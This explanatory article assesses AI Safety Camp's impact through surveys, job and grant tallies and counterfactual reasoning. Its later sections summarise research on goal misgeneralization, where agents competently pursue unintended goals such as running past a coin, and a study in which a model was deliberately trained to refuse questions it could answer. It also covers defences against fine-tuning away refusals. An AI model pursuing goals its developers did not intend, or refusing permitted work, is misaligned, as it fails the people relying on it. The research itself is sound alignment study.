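# Impact assessments of AI Safety Camp: research outputs, alumni careers and the counterfactual

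## What AI Safety Camp does and what an assessment has to estimate

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time programme for people who want to start working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The organisers place participants in small teams, and each team now spends about three months on one project. Most projects are research, on subjects from the theory of rational agents to the inner workings of language models. A minority are advocacy, usually for slowing or stopping the development of the most powerful systems. The camp began in 2018 and reached its eleventh edition in early 2026. Its organisers number the editions, so AISC6 is the sixth.

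The organisers, a few outsiders and the consultancy Arb Research have all tried to work out what the camp produces. Papers, blog posts, the jobs former participants hold and the organisations they founded are easy to list, but it is much harder to tell how much of this would exist without the camp. People who give up their evenings to work on AI risk were interested in the subject before they applied, and some would have found another way into the field.

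### How a project runs

Linda Linsefors came up with the idea for AI Safety Camp around a conference in November 2017. She and the other organisers meant the first edition, which had no teachers, for people who already believed that AI safety mattered and who wanted research practice or collaborators. The camp does not try to persuade sceptics. For the 2024 edition, it asked applicants to have some relevant study or skill and to explain what they would add to a particular project. Participants can work from any time zone alongside a degree or a day job, and the camp says it has had newcomers from backgrounds as different as law and hardware design.

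A research lead (now called a "project lead") proposes each project and runs it. For research projects in AISC11, AI Safety Camp required leads to have some research experience, and a year of a doctorate, an earlier AI safety programme or an internship at a safety organisation was enough. The organisers comment on each draft plan, speak with the prospective lead and judge the revised version. They then publish the accepted plans, newcomers apply to the ones they like, and each lead picks a team. Newcomers may apply to any number of projects but join only one, because people who joined two teams usually dropped out of one.

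AI Safety Camp sets a low bar for projects. For the 2024 edition it turned down only a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest, partly because the organisers were working unpaid and had little time for vetting. The organisers also want the bar to be low. In the discussion under the camp's January 2024 fundraising appeal, Linsefors contrasted it with MATS, a selective fellowship that pairs promising researchers with well-known mentors. Linsefors argued that no selection process is perfect and that the camp picks up people whom such a fellowship misses, some of whom later go on to MATS. This matters for any assessment because a place on a team could make the most difference to people with few other ways into the field, though they may also be less likely to become researchers at all.

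In 2023 AI Safety Camp expected team members to work at least ten hours a week, including meetings. The organisers asked for five hours in 2024 and returned to ten for 2025. Ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours, less than a month of full-time work. The organisers had no money for stipends when they invited project proposals for AISC11.

At the end each team presents its work, and it usually has some output by then. Fourteen teams presented at the closing online weekend in 2023, and AI Safety Camp reported that some had since published a paper or a post and that most were continuing their work. The outputs planned for AISC11 varied widely. One advertised project would simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs and produce a working paper, the code and a checklist for regulators. Another team aimed to start a YouTube channel and reach 1,000 subscribers. Marcel Mir,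 a law graduate, recalls on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that a 2024 team began with a simple technical way to meet a European rule on disclosing training data and ended by submitting its proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office.

The camp's format has changed considerably, so findings about one edition may not carry over to another. At the first camp, in spring 2018, 21 people spent ten days in a hostel on Gran Canaria after six weeks of online preparation. Participants proposed the topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones. AISC4 moved online in 2020 when COVID struck, and recent editions have also been online. Since AISC8 in 2023, projects have been proposed by research leads, who often don't have an established reputation. The camp has also grown. AISC9, in 2024, had 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff up to then, according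 to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

### From hours worked to difference made

An assessment of the camp has to trace its activities, outputs, outcomes and impact, each of which is harder to measure than the one before. The activity is the time people spend on a project. Outputs are what the project produces, such as a paper, a post, a dataset or a policy submission. Outcomes come later, such as when a participant takes a job or wins a grant, or former teammates found an organisation. Impact is the difference all this makes compared with a world that had no camp.

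AI Safety Camp's activity is easy to count because the organisers know whom they admitted. Its reported totals of 74 teams and 251 participants over the first eight editions leave little room for dispute.

Research outputs are public, but they appear late and are hard to attribute to the camp. When Linsefors and the other organisers wrote up the first camp, one team was still drafting a paper, which appeared in 2021 as *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A count in 2018 would have missed this paper, and an assessor in 2022 would have had to decide how much of three years' work to credit to six weeks of preparation and ten days in a hostel. Counting papers also ignores their quality. Holton and Yagudin (2024) did not try to measure quality in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* because it is so hard to judge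 in safety research.

To measure outcomes, an assessor has to trace participants years after the camp. The assessor can survey them, but as Holton and Yagudin point out, surveys tend to attract the people with the strongest opinions, good or bad. Looking participants up instead reveals only what they have made public. Even a well-documented outcome can be hard to interpret. The first camp's organisers had hoped that at least three participants would get funding or a research role in AI safety within a year, and they reached that target in less than a month. By then Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had funded one of the teams to continue its work. The camp clearly contributed to the grant, because the team had formed for the camp, but its members might have stayed in the field anyway. The organisers noted that many participants were already junior researchers or had made up their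 minds beforehand.

Estimating impact also requires estimating what would have happened without the camp and whether the work does any good. The people involved disagree about the second question. AI Safety Camp lists a job at OpenAI among the positions its alumni took, but adds a few lines later that it considers positions at OpenAI net negative. Holton and Yagudin assume that more AI safety research is good, but say this may be false if the research is ineffective or itself increases the risk.

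### One participant, two histories

Suppose a physics graduate named Ines, who works in data analysis, applies to the 2023 edition. In one scenario, a research lead takes her on. She works on the project in the evenings, her team publishes a blog post, she gets to know people in the field, and in 2025 she starts a full-time research job in AI safety. In the other scenario, there is no camp. Ines has the same interests, savings and friends, but she spends those evenings on something else.

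The camp's counterfactual impact on Ines is the difference between the two histories. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe the difference, and every assessment method is a way of guessing what would have happened in the other.

If Ines would have stayed in data analysis for good without the camp, the camp has produced a conversion, meaning that someone enters AI safety research who would not otherwise have done so. If she would have taken a different course and started a similar job in 2026, the camp has produced an acceleration, meaning that someone who was going to enter anyway does so sooner or better prepared. If she would have had the same job in the same month with the same skills, the camp had no impact on her career, even if she enjoyed it. The impact can also be negative. Linsefors mentions a participant who regretted joining, having concluded that they would have learned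 more by spending the time on other things.

Real alumni have to make the same guess about themselves. Ariel Gil, whose work at the AI Standards Lab grew out of a camp project, estimates on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that the camp brought forward full-time work in the field by at least a year. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, thinks the camp may have helped in winning a fellowship but sees no way of knowing how much.

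An assessment's result depends heavily on whether it counts the participants the camp converted or those it accelerated. If Ines goes on to work in the field for twenty years, converting her adds twenty years of research, while bringing her in a year early adds roughly one. A camp that accelerates twenty people therefore does about as much as a camp that converts one, but a head count of new researchers leaves out the twenty. A survey question about whether the camp was useful doesn't distinguish the two groups, because both can truthfully answer yes. Holton and Yagudin counted conversions, assuming these were the camp's most important effect, and estimated that the camp converted 5–10% of participants.

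What would have happened without the camp also depends on the year. In 2018 someone like Ines had few other programmes to turn to. By early 2025 AI Safety Camp was telling donors that there were many, so someone like her would have had a better chance of getting into AI safety another way, and the camp could claim less credit for her.

Then there is the matter of how Ines came to be in the camp. She applied because she had been reading about AI risk for a year, and the lead chose her because she could already program. Both facts make a safety job more likely in either history. This is the selection effect: alumni do well partly because the people who apply and get in were already heading that way. Some invented numbers show how large it can be. Say that 30 of 100 participants work in AI safety three years later, that 24 of the 100 would have done so without the camp, and that among 100 comparable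 graduates who never applied the figure is 10. The gap between participants and non-applicants then splits into two parts:

(30 − 10) = (30 − 24) + (24 − 10)

In this example, 30 participants became researchers and 24 of them would have done so without the camp, so the camp added 6. In the comparison group, 10 people became researchers. The gap between the groups is 20, and the 14 that the camp did not add come from selection. An assessor can find the 30 and, with some effort, the 10. But the camp's effect depends on the 24, which the assessor can't look up and has to estimate.

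### Who has assessed the camp, and who paid

The question became pressing in 2023, when the organisers were short of money. They had frozen $255,000 of earlier grants because the money came from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that might have to reclaim it, and AI Safety Camp went into its ninth edition with nothing left for salaries. The usual funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that had supported earlier camps, had declined, so the organisers turned to private donors.

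The assessments, in order of date, are these:

- Spring 2018: the organisers of the first camp collected a feedback form on the last day and published a short summary of the results in June. It was part of running the camp, which cost €11,572. The donors were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three individuals.
- May 2022: Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, published conclusions from interviews with a sample of participants and mentors. The camp did not commission the work.
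- Summer 2022: Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked people in and around the field to rate two dozen resources, the camp among them. Filan mainly wanted to find out how useful the podcast was. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped to shape and promote the survey, and the camp had no part in commissioning it.
- From late 2023: the organisers wrote a series of funding cases, with lists of the papers, jobs, grants and organisations that they trace to the camp. They wrote these to raise money. In the winter of 2024–25 AI Safety Camp was citing at least 43 jobs and 10 organisations.
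- 23 January 2024: Arb Research published its assessment, the only one of the five built around an estimate of how many people would not have entered the field without the camp. The organisers commissioned it. Arb's directors, one of them Yagudin, are alumni of the camp, and although Holton investigated independently, the organisers had the chance to comment before publication. They were already using a preliminary figure from it the next day, in an appeal to donors with the title "This might be the last AI Safety Camp".

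## The organisers' own surveys and tallies of jobs, grants and organisations

Linsefors and the other organisers summarised a feedback form from the last day of the first camp. By their account, at least two of the 21 participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more said they felt more motivated to do research or more confident about it. The organisers did not publish the questions or say how many people answered, so the remaining participants may have felt no change or may not have filled in the form.

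Answers given on the last day of a camp can't reveal much about careers. The two people who changed their plans had only stated an intention, and nobody else can check whether they followed through because the organisers did not identify them. In their original proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, the organisers hoped that each team would produce the kernel of a paper, and they later aimed for at least three promising drafts. When they wrote up the camp, they thought it too soon to judge whether they had met that target. AI Safety Camp's public spreadsheet of outputs lists only one paper from that edition, so the camp probably fell short. The organisers met their other target, for funding and research roles, within a month, but one grant to one team may have been enough to meet it.

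### What participants said after the second camp

AI Safety Camp published much fuller results from a later form, which 21 people filled in. The results do not identify the edition, but it was probably the second camp, in October 2018, because respondents mention Prague, a venue at Loutí and "the first camp". The outputs spreadsheet lists 26 people on that edition's teams. If those were all the participants, about four in five answered. The true response rate could be different, because the spreadsheet leaves out any team that produced nothing and may include people who dropped out before the retreat.

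Respondents rated the camp 4.76 on average, on a scale of one to five, and nobody gave it less than a four. Their willingness to recommend future camps to a friend or colleague averaged 4.71, and the venue averaged 4.86 despite several complaints about flies. They rated the weeks before the retreat much lower, giving 3.33 to the online preparation and 3.19 to the way participants came up with research topics. Some had teammates who lost interest or never turned up, and one respondent's team had in effect lost half its members.

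The organisers asked about the application process, the interview, the food, the ideal size of a team (most people said four) and whether the work became less productive after a certain number of days. They did not ask what plans people had before the camp, or what they would have done with the ten days otherwise. The answers must have helped whoever ran the next camp, but they are of little use for estimating impact.

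A few respondents touched on the question unprompted. One advised the organisers to favour people with no easy way of making contacts in the field, the group for whom the camp could make the most difference. Another expected teams to leave with results good enough to present but not to publish.

The published answers may also make participants' experience look better than it was. The organisers reworded some complaints about individual participants to protect their privacy, and Linsefors and the other organisers had described a first camp where everyone got along well. But Oliver Habryka, a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), wrote in a 2019 assessment, based on participants' reviews, that conflict between people seemed to have harmed many participants' experience. The assessment is reproduced in the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021), a report on a later round of grants.

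No comparable answers appear to be public for any later edition. Before the LTFF gave the camp another $85,000 in 2021, Habryka sent some past participants a survey about how they had benefited. Some reported very large benefits, and none had noticed serious harm. Everyone Habryka contacted thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less valuable than what they would have done instead. Unlike the organisers' own form, this compares the camp with an alternative. But Habryka did not report how many people answered or how they were chosen. Habryka also spoke to alumni who had since done promising work, who were the most likely to be grateful.

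In a late 2023 appeal to donors, AI Safety Camp acknowledged that it had not comprehensively surveyed where its alumni had gone. The organisers had by then commissioned Arb Research to run such a survey. Holton and Yagudin report that 24 people replied, about 10% of participants from all the camps. The organisers themselves had received 21 replies from a single edition.

### How the organisers keep count

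The organisers have no proper survey, so they compile their record from what they come across. Their outputs spreadsheet has a row for each paper, post or piece of software, with the edition, the team, a link and a column for comments. At the top, they invite readers to add missing work. This method favours alumni who publish under their own names and stay in touch.

The organisers are more candid in their comments than in the totals on their fundraising pages. Beside one post from the first camp, they noted the author's estimate that only about a quarter of the work was done as part of the camp. They say the second camp probably contributed little to another post, by Jan Kulveit, because Kulveit was busy with other things during the retreat. Adam Shimi was already working on goal-directedness, the study of what it means for a system to pursue a goal, before applying to AISC4, and Remmelt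 Ellen, one of the organisers, thought Shimi would probably have written about as much without the camp. An assessor needs counterfactual judgements like this, but the organisers made very few of them and left the posts on the list. They also entered one AISC9 paper twice, once with its team's name and once without, so counting the rows would give too high a total.

To count jobs and grants, the organisers look up alumni on LinkedIn, search grantmakers' websites and rely on people writing in. They missed a good deal this way. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, commented on AI Safety Camp's appeal for its tenth edition that it left out a $125,000 LTFF grant to a project begun at AISC6. The organisers added the grant, which made up a fifth of their revised total. They had also missed two of the four alumni whom Bushnaq first counted at Apollo. After further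 checking, the count rose to six, including both of Apollo's co-founders.

Bushnaq also mentioned later grants related to the same project, and the organisers had still not listed any of them a year later. The organisers say that many more alumni work on AI safety as doctoral students or independent researchers, but they leave these alumni out of the list of positions. The record therefore omits some of what alumni have done. It can still overstate the camp's effect, because the organisers include alumni's jobs and organisations without establishing that the camp contributed to them.

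### Follow-on grants

The organisers' total for grants to projects that began at the camp rose from $613,000 in the appeal for AISC10 to $1.4 million in the appeal for AISC11 the following winter. The $1.4 million is rounded from itemised grants that add up to $1.378 million. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Edition | Project | Appeal for AISC10 | Appeal for AISC11 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
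| AISC1 | Bounded Rationality | 30 | 30 |
| AISC3 | Modelling Cooperation | 240 | 240 |
| AISC4 | Survey | 5 | 5 |
| AISC5 | Pessimistic Agents | 3 | 3 |
| AISC5 | Multi-Objective Alignment | 20 | 46 |
| AISC6 | Language Models as Tools for Alignment | 10 | 10 |
| AISC6 | Modularity | 125 | 125 |
| AISC7 | AGI Inherent Non-Safety | 170 | 305 |
| AISC8 | Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI | 10 | 594 |
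| AISC9 | Data Disclosure | – | 10 |
| AISC9 | VAISU | – | 10 |
| | **Total** | **613** | **1,378** |

Two projects account for about 65% of the money and 94% of the increase between the two appeals, so the total more than doubled mainly because funders gave more to teams already on the list. Only nine of the 74 teams in the first eight editions appear in the table, so few teams received anything close to the average obtained by dividing $1.4 million by the number of teams.

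The larger of the two, Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI, is the better evidence for the camp. It appears to be the AISC8 project that grew into AI Standards Lab, and a member of the founding team wrote in a comment on the earlier appeal that the lab would not exist without the camp. Its grants included $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had no stake in making the camp look good. Open Philanthropy had turned down the organisers' 2023 request to replace their frozen FTX money.

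AGI Inherent Non-Safety is harder to credit to the camp. Ellen leads this attempt to show formally that nobody could control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Ellen has helped run the camp since the first edition and did not need it to enter the field. The camp may have helped Ellen find collaborators, but Ellen might well have sought the same $305,000 without it. Without the project, the total is about $1.07 million. VAISU, the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, is a similar but much smaller case, because Linsefors started both the unconference and the camp.

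One of the smallest entries in the table, for $3,000, is almost certainly a grant for work at the camp itself rather than follow-on money. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave David Reber $3,273 to work on "pessimistic" agents, which act cautiously when they are unsure, and Reber planned to do this work at the camp. The organisers did not list a similar LTFF grant, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *6-month support for self study and development in ML and AI Safety*, that supported Artem Karpov during work on a camp project. Neither grant changes the total much, but it is hard to see a rule that would include one and leave out the other.

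A grant is useful evidence because someone other than the organisers looked at the project and decided to fund it. But it is also a cost, since the Policy Proposals team's funders could have spent the $594,000 on other work. The gain is whatever the team achieved beyond what that other work would have achieved.

### 43 jobs and 10 organisations

In the appeal for AISC11, AI Safety Camp told donors that helping newcomers to learn by working on projects had led to 43 jobs for alumni in AI safety. The same appeal lists at least 57 positions, made up of 29 jobs, 1 contract, 4 scholars, 7 internships and at least 16 founders. No combination of these categories adds up to 43. The organisers may have worked from a different version of the list, or they may have counted people rather than positions. The 29 jobs are the better figure to use because the list names the employers.

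Even the 29 may include some people twice, since someone could have done an internship at one organisation and then taken a job at another. The organisers give no names or dates, and they don't show how many of these people still hold the positions. The first nine editions filled about 400 places, counting returning participants each time, so there is roughly one listed position for every seven places. That ratio is not a success rate, because many positions are missing from the list and some people probably account for several.

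The figure of 10 organisations matches the organisers' list. The updated appeal for AISC10 listed eight organisations and 22 jobs, and the organisers then added Stop AI (a campaign against building AGI) and an organisation they abbreviate as AISAF. The figure covers organisations that alumni founded, whether or not the camp helped them do so. The organisers name only three as having come out of conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. For the other seven, the list shows only that a founder once took part, though some of those founders may owe a great deal to the camp.

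AI Safety Support has the same problem as Ellen's project, since the organisers credit Linsefors with starting it. AI Standards Lab is probably the strongest of the three, but the organisers count it several times. If it did grow out of the Policy Proposals project, one successful team accounts for $594,000 of the grants, one of the organisations, at least two founders and a job. These are all fair descriptions of what happened, but they are not separate pieces of evidence.

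The organisers have since stopped giving totals. In a 2026 appeal for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that participants had kept finding jobs and starting organisations, and linked to lists of outputs. For the tenth edition, it described the results project by project and mentioned in general terms that some had led to follow-up grants or full-time work. These descriptions make it easier to see what each team did, but readers can't tell from them how many jobs to add to the earlier count of 43.

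### Whether a job at an AI company counts as a success

The organisers kept the job at OpenAI on the list, although they consider it net negative. They also have serious concerns about positions at other companies trying to build AGI. They added these views to the appeal for AISC10 as an update, with the word "now", so their view had apparently hardened over time.

Ellen went further in the discussion under the appeal for AISC11, writing that alumni who had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind would be a reason not to donate. Ellen worries about safety-washing, in which a company makes a dangerous system look safe instead of limiting what it builds. In Ellen's view, some alignment researchers at OpenAI had contributed by publicly and confidently claiming that AGI could be made safe, and others had developed shallow techniques that made its products easier to sell. Ellen presented these as personal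 opinions and expected the other organisers to differ. Many people in the field disagree because they think safety researchers can do the most good where the most powerful models are built.

Some donors, by contrast, have doubts about the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI. Austin Chen, who gave a small sum to AISC11, was reluctant to support them, partly because such campaigns polarise people and partly because getting AGI sooner might be good. Someone with Chen's doubts might not count the two jobs at Pause AI, or the founder of Stop AI, as successes. Ellen was most excited about the prospect of more projects on stopping or pausing AI.

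To turn the list into an estimate of impact, an assessor would have to give each position two numbers, and then add up the products:

impact = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p is the probability that the alumnus holds the position because of the camp, and v is how much good the position does. A plain count sets both to 1 for every position. The surveys and tallies give almost no information about p, and for some positions the people involved disagree about whether v is positive or negative.

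Few of the 57 positions are openly disputed. Five are at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and three are at Pause AI or Stop AI. These eight could still matter a great deal, since one influential person at a leading company may do more good or harm than a dozen others on the list. Chen did not try to work this out, and attributed the decision to donate mostly to what other people had written about the camp.

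## Research that began at the camp, including goal misgeneralization

The camp's research is easier to assess than a list of its alumni's jobs, because anyone can read a paper and see who has built on it. The best-known paper is probably *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a video-game agent that runs past the coin it should collect. A team at AISC5 ran the experiments in 2021, and Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described them that year in an earlier version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch, Lee Sharkey, Jacob Pfau and David Krueger published the revised version in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

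### The agent that ignored the coin

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn reward. Developers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, and the agent learns it. The AISC5 team studied a failure that can happen even when the reward is right. Two goals may call for the same behaviour throughout training, so an agent earns full reward whichever it learns. If the goals later call for different behaviour, the agent may go on skilfully pursuing the wrong one.

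The team first called this an objective robustness failure and later renamed it goal misgeneralization. They defined it as occurring when an agent trained on a reward R scores poorly on R in a changed environment because it competently acts as if it were maximising some other reward R′. The agent need not represent R′ internally, but describing it as pursuing R′ must make its behaviour easier to predict, which rules out an agent that breaks down and moves at random. Koch and colleagues thought it important to distinguish incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while an agent with the wrong goal can do more harm as it becomes more capable.

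The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The team trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then put the coin in random places the agent could still reach. The agent crossed the levels as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, sometimes bumping into the coin by accident.

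The problem was not peculiar to the team's own agents. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, also put another research group's published CoinRun agent into the modified levels, and it ran past the coin in the same way. (Koch posts under the name jbkjr.)

The team then tested how much variety in training would prevent the failure. They trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the more often the coin moved, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Adam Shimi, an alumnus of AISC4, pointed out in a comment on the team's post that moving the coin in even 2% of levels cut the failures to about a third. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when the coin had moved more in training. Shimi guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but were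 not yet competent at anything more complicated.

Three further experiments took place in mazes. In one, the agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when the team moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another, an agent trained to find a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always chose the star. The third maze contained keys and chests. Opening each chest used up a key, and only chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

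If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the reward doesn't distinguish the two goals, so a sceptic could object that the coin result is inevitable. Koch and colleagues agree that the agent can't tell the goals apart, and argue that this makes the problem hard, since in realistic environments many things accompany reward in training and may stop doing so later. They claim only that the failure can occur, and acknowledge that their experiments don't prove it will occur in systems people care about. The keys experiment is a better answer to the sceptic, because the agent came to overvalue keys even though it never got a reward for picking one up in training.

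### How much the paper owes to the camp

The idea came from outside the team. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, published a plan for demonstrating this kind of failure, called it the experiment Hubinger would most like someone to do, and offered to help. Within days Matthew Barnett designed the maze with keys and chests. Rohin Shah had drawn up a plan similar to Hubinger's, but did not intend to work on it soon and encouraged others to take it up. The AISC5 team took the cheese maze from Hubinger and the keys from Barnett, and thanked Hubinger and Shah for guidance throughout the project.

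In their acknowledgements, the authors credit five of the camp's organisers with bringing them together. One of the five, Max Chiswick, also helped to adapt the code for training the agents, after working on another project with computer-generated games at AISC4. The camp and Open Philanthropy both funded the work, and much of the idea came from people outside the camp. The authors do not say, in the paper or the post, whether any of them would have run the experiments without the camp.

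Much also happened after the camp. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2021, still under its original title. The 2022 version lists Krueger as an author but not James Le, who was one of the five original authors. Laurent Orseau joined too late to be on the conference's official author list but is listed on the authors' own copy of the paper.

The 2022 version also adds a more formal way to tell a misdirected agent from a broken one, which the team had considered outside the scope of the original project. It compares two explanations of a path τ through a grid. One is that something was heading for a goal, and the other is that a fixed rule chose each move from whatever was directly ahead. For a possible goal R, the probability of the path is

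p(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

where ε is how often the traveller moves at random instead of towards the goal. The authors give every possible goal the same weight in advance, and do a similar calculation for the fixed rules. They designed four kinds of artificial path on which to try the method. One of these imitates the cheese agent, since the path keeps leading to the old goal after the true goal has moved.

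Other people had the same idea, so we can roughly guess what would have happened without the camp. Plans for the experiments had been public for well over a year, and as far as the team knew, nobody had carried one out. Shah was glad that someone had "finally" run them. In October 2022, a group at the AI company DeepMind published its own examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), 17 months after the AISC5 team's first paper. The camp may therefore have brought a convincing demonstration forward by a year or so.

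This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Somebody else might have taken up Hubinger's offer in summer 2021. But Shah had advised the AISC5 team and the DeepMind paper cites its results, so without the camp that paper might have come later or looked different. Either way, the camp seems more likely to have sped up the AISC5 team's research than to have produced work that would otherwise never have been done.

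### What later researchers did with the result

The DeepMind group extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, it is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues gave a large language model, Gopher, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems in which exactly two quantities were unknown and the model had to ask for them. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. In another example, an agent that had learned to follow an expert around a course also followed a saboteur, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points.

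Some researchers have tried to fix the original failure. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a standard agent, trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps, with one that kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there. It reports that the second agent generalised to the correct goal.

Others have tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then let every agent choose between pairs of objects, in 276 combinations. The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

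P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the rest, which object the agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. In these mazes shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, whereas the AISC5 agent had followed colour, preferring the yellow star to the red gem. The AISC5 team had shown that an agent can generalise in an unexpected way, but its one gem experiment was a poor guide to whether other agents would favour colour or shape.

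Researchers have also applied this distinction between skill and goal to language models. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, cite the ICML paper as a case of capable behaviour that developers did not intend. They trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer B questions, but it had learned to behave like Alice, who refuses them. The researchers deliberately caused this failure and do not expect natural ones to look much like it.

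Citations alone are weaker evidence of influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the ICML paper, and so does *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which presents a benchmark for chatbot advice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the ICML paper's distinction and calls it sensible, but says its own work was not based on it. Still, researchers in 2026 were designing experiments around the problem the AISC5 team demonstrated five years earlier.

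### Modularity, European standards and harmful fine-tuning

The modularity project at AISC6 produced no paper at the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall studied why some networks, biological or artificial, divide into parts that work mostly independently. They published four forum posts: an introduction, a survey of theories from biology, an attempted definition, and a list of ten experiments they hoped others would run. An assessment based only on papers would have given the project a zero in 2022. The camp had brought the three together as part of a larger team, in an edition where established mentors proposed the projects. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for further work, and in January 2024 Bushnaq wrote that the project was essentially still going at Apollo Research.

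The AISC8 team whose project became AI Standards Lab aimed to write text for the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. Its leader, Koen Holtman, and some of its outside collaborators were already members of JTC21, the European committee that drafts these standards. According to AI Safety Camp, the seven participants turned findings from the academic literature into draft passages in the committee's format, mainly on how to analyse and manage the risks of general-purpose AI. They planned a second phase with new contributors for the rest of 2023. The camp therefore supplied the people who did the drafting, but their work was worthwhile because Holtman had access to the committee. Ariel Gil, one of the seven, wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page in January 2025 that the standards were close to completion and would have been a lot weaker without the project. Gil works at the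 lab and so has a stake in the claim, but an outsider could check it by comparing the team's drafts with the standards that the committee adopts.

Domenic Rosati's team at AISC9 worked on protecting language models whose weights are public. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone can undo this by training them a little further on harmful examples. The team's method, representation noising, makes a model's internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise, which leaves little for the extra training to build on. The team released its paper on the method in May 2024, and NeurIPS accepted it later that year. The team had already published a first paper on the problem in February, early in the edition, so Rosati probably arrived with much of the thinking done. The camp still gave Rosati collaborators, and an earlier edition may have helped with the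 thinking too, since Rosati had been on a team at AISC8 led by Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the goal misgeneralization paper.

### The dispute over the publication record

When the organisers appealed for money in January 2024, Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the camp was still any good. Kwa found that all but two of the papers on its fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in what Kwa considered a second-tier journal and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop, so neither was at a top conference. Kwa counted 52 participants in the most recent completed edition and thought two papers was a poor rate of publication, since the 2022 and 2023 groups had both had time to publish.

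Kwa dated the goal misgeneralization paper by its first release in 2021. It would be a third recent paper, and one at a top conference, if dated by its ICML publication in 2022. But Kwa was asking about recent editions of the camp, so the year of the camp matters more than the year of the conference. The fundraising page also left out a December 2023 AISC8 paper on how networks similar to language models solve mazes. Representation noising came a few months too late for Kwa to consider.

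Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers, so the rate had hardly changed. It listed six from the four years to 2021 and two from the next two years, a fall from 1.5 a year to 1. One more paper in the later period would have removed the difference. Bushnaq also doubted that papers were a good guide to the camp's value, or even to the quality of professional safety organisations.

Remmelt Ellen answered that the camp does not try to get participants into selective journals or conferences. Ellen thought that the papers were produced without anyone aiming for them, and that much of the most valued work in AI safety did not first appear in peer-reviewed journals. Ellen pointed Kwa to a fuller list of about 50 outputs, most of them forum posts. Kwa, who had found conferences very useful, replied that they offer contact with experienced researchers, and that peer review is a basic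 check that work is new, clearly explained and up to a minimum standard.

The longer list is also an imperfect measure of research, because it has three entries for the goal misgeneralization project, including a YouTube video about it by Robert Miles, and four for the modularity project. Ellen suggested that it would be worrying if later editions produced relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs, which is a fair test. The organisers' list has three papers from the first two editions, which had about 47 participants, and four from AISC9, which had 159. That is about one paper for every 16 participants in the first two editions and one for every 40 in AISC9. AISC9 may yet produce more, because one of the three early papers took three years, though the other two took no more than about a year. The organisers also asked AISC9 participants for only five hours a week.

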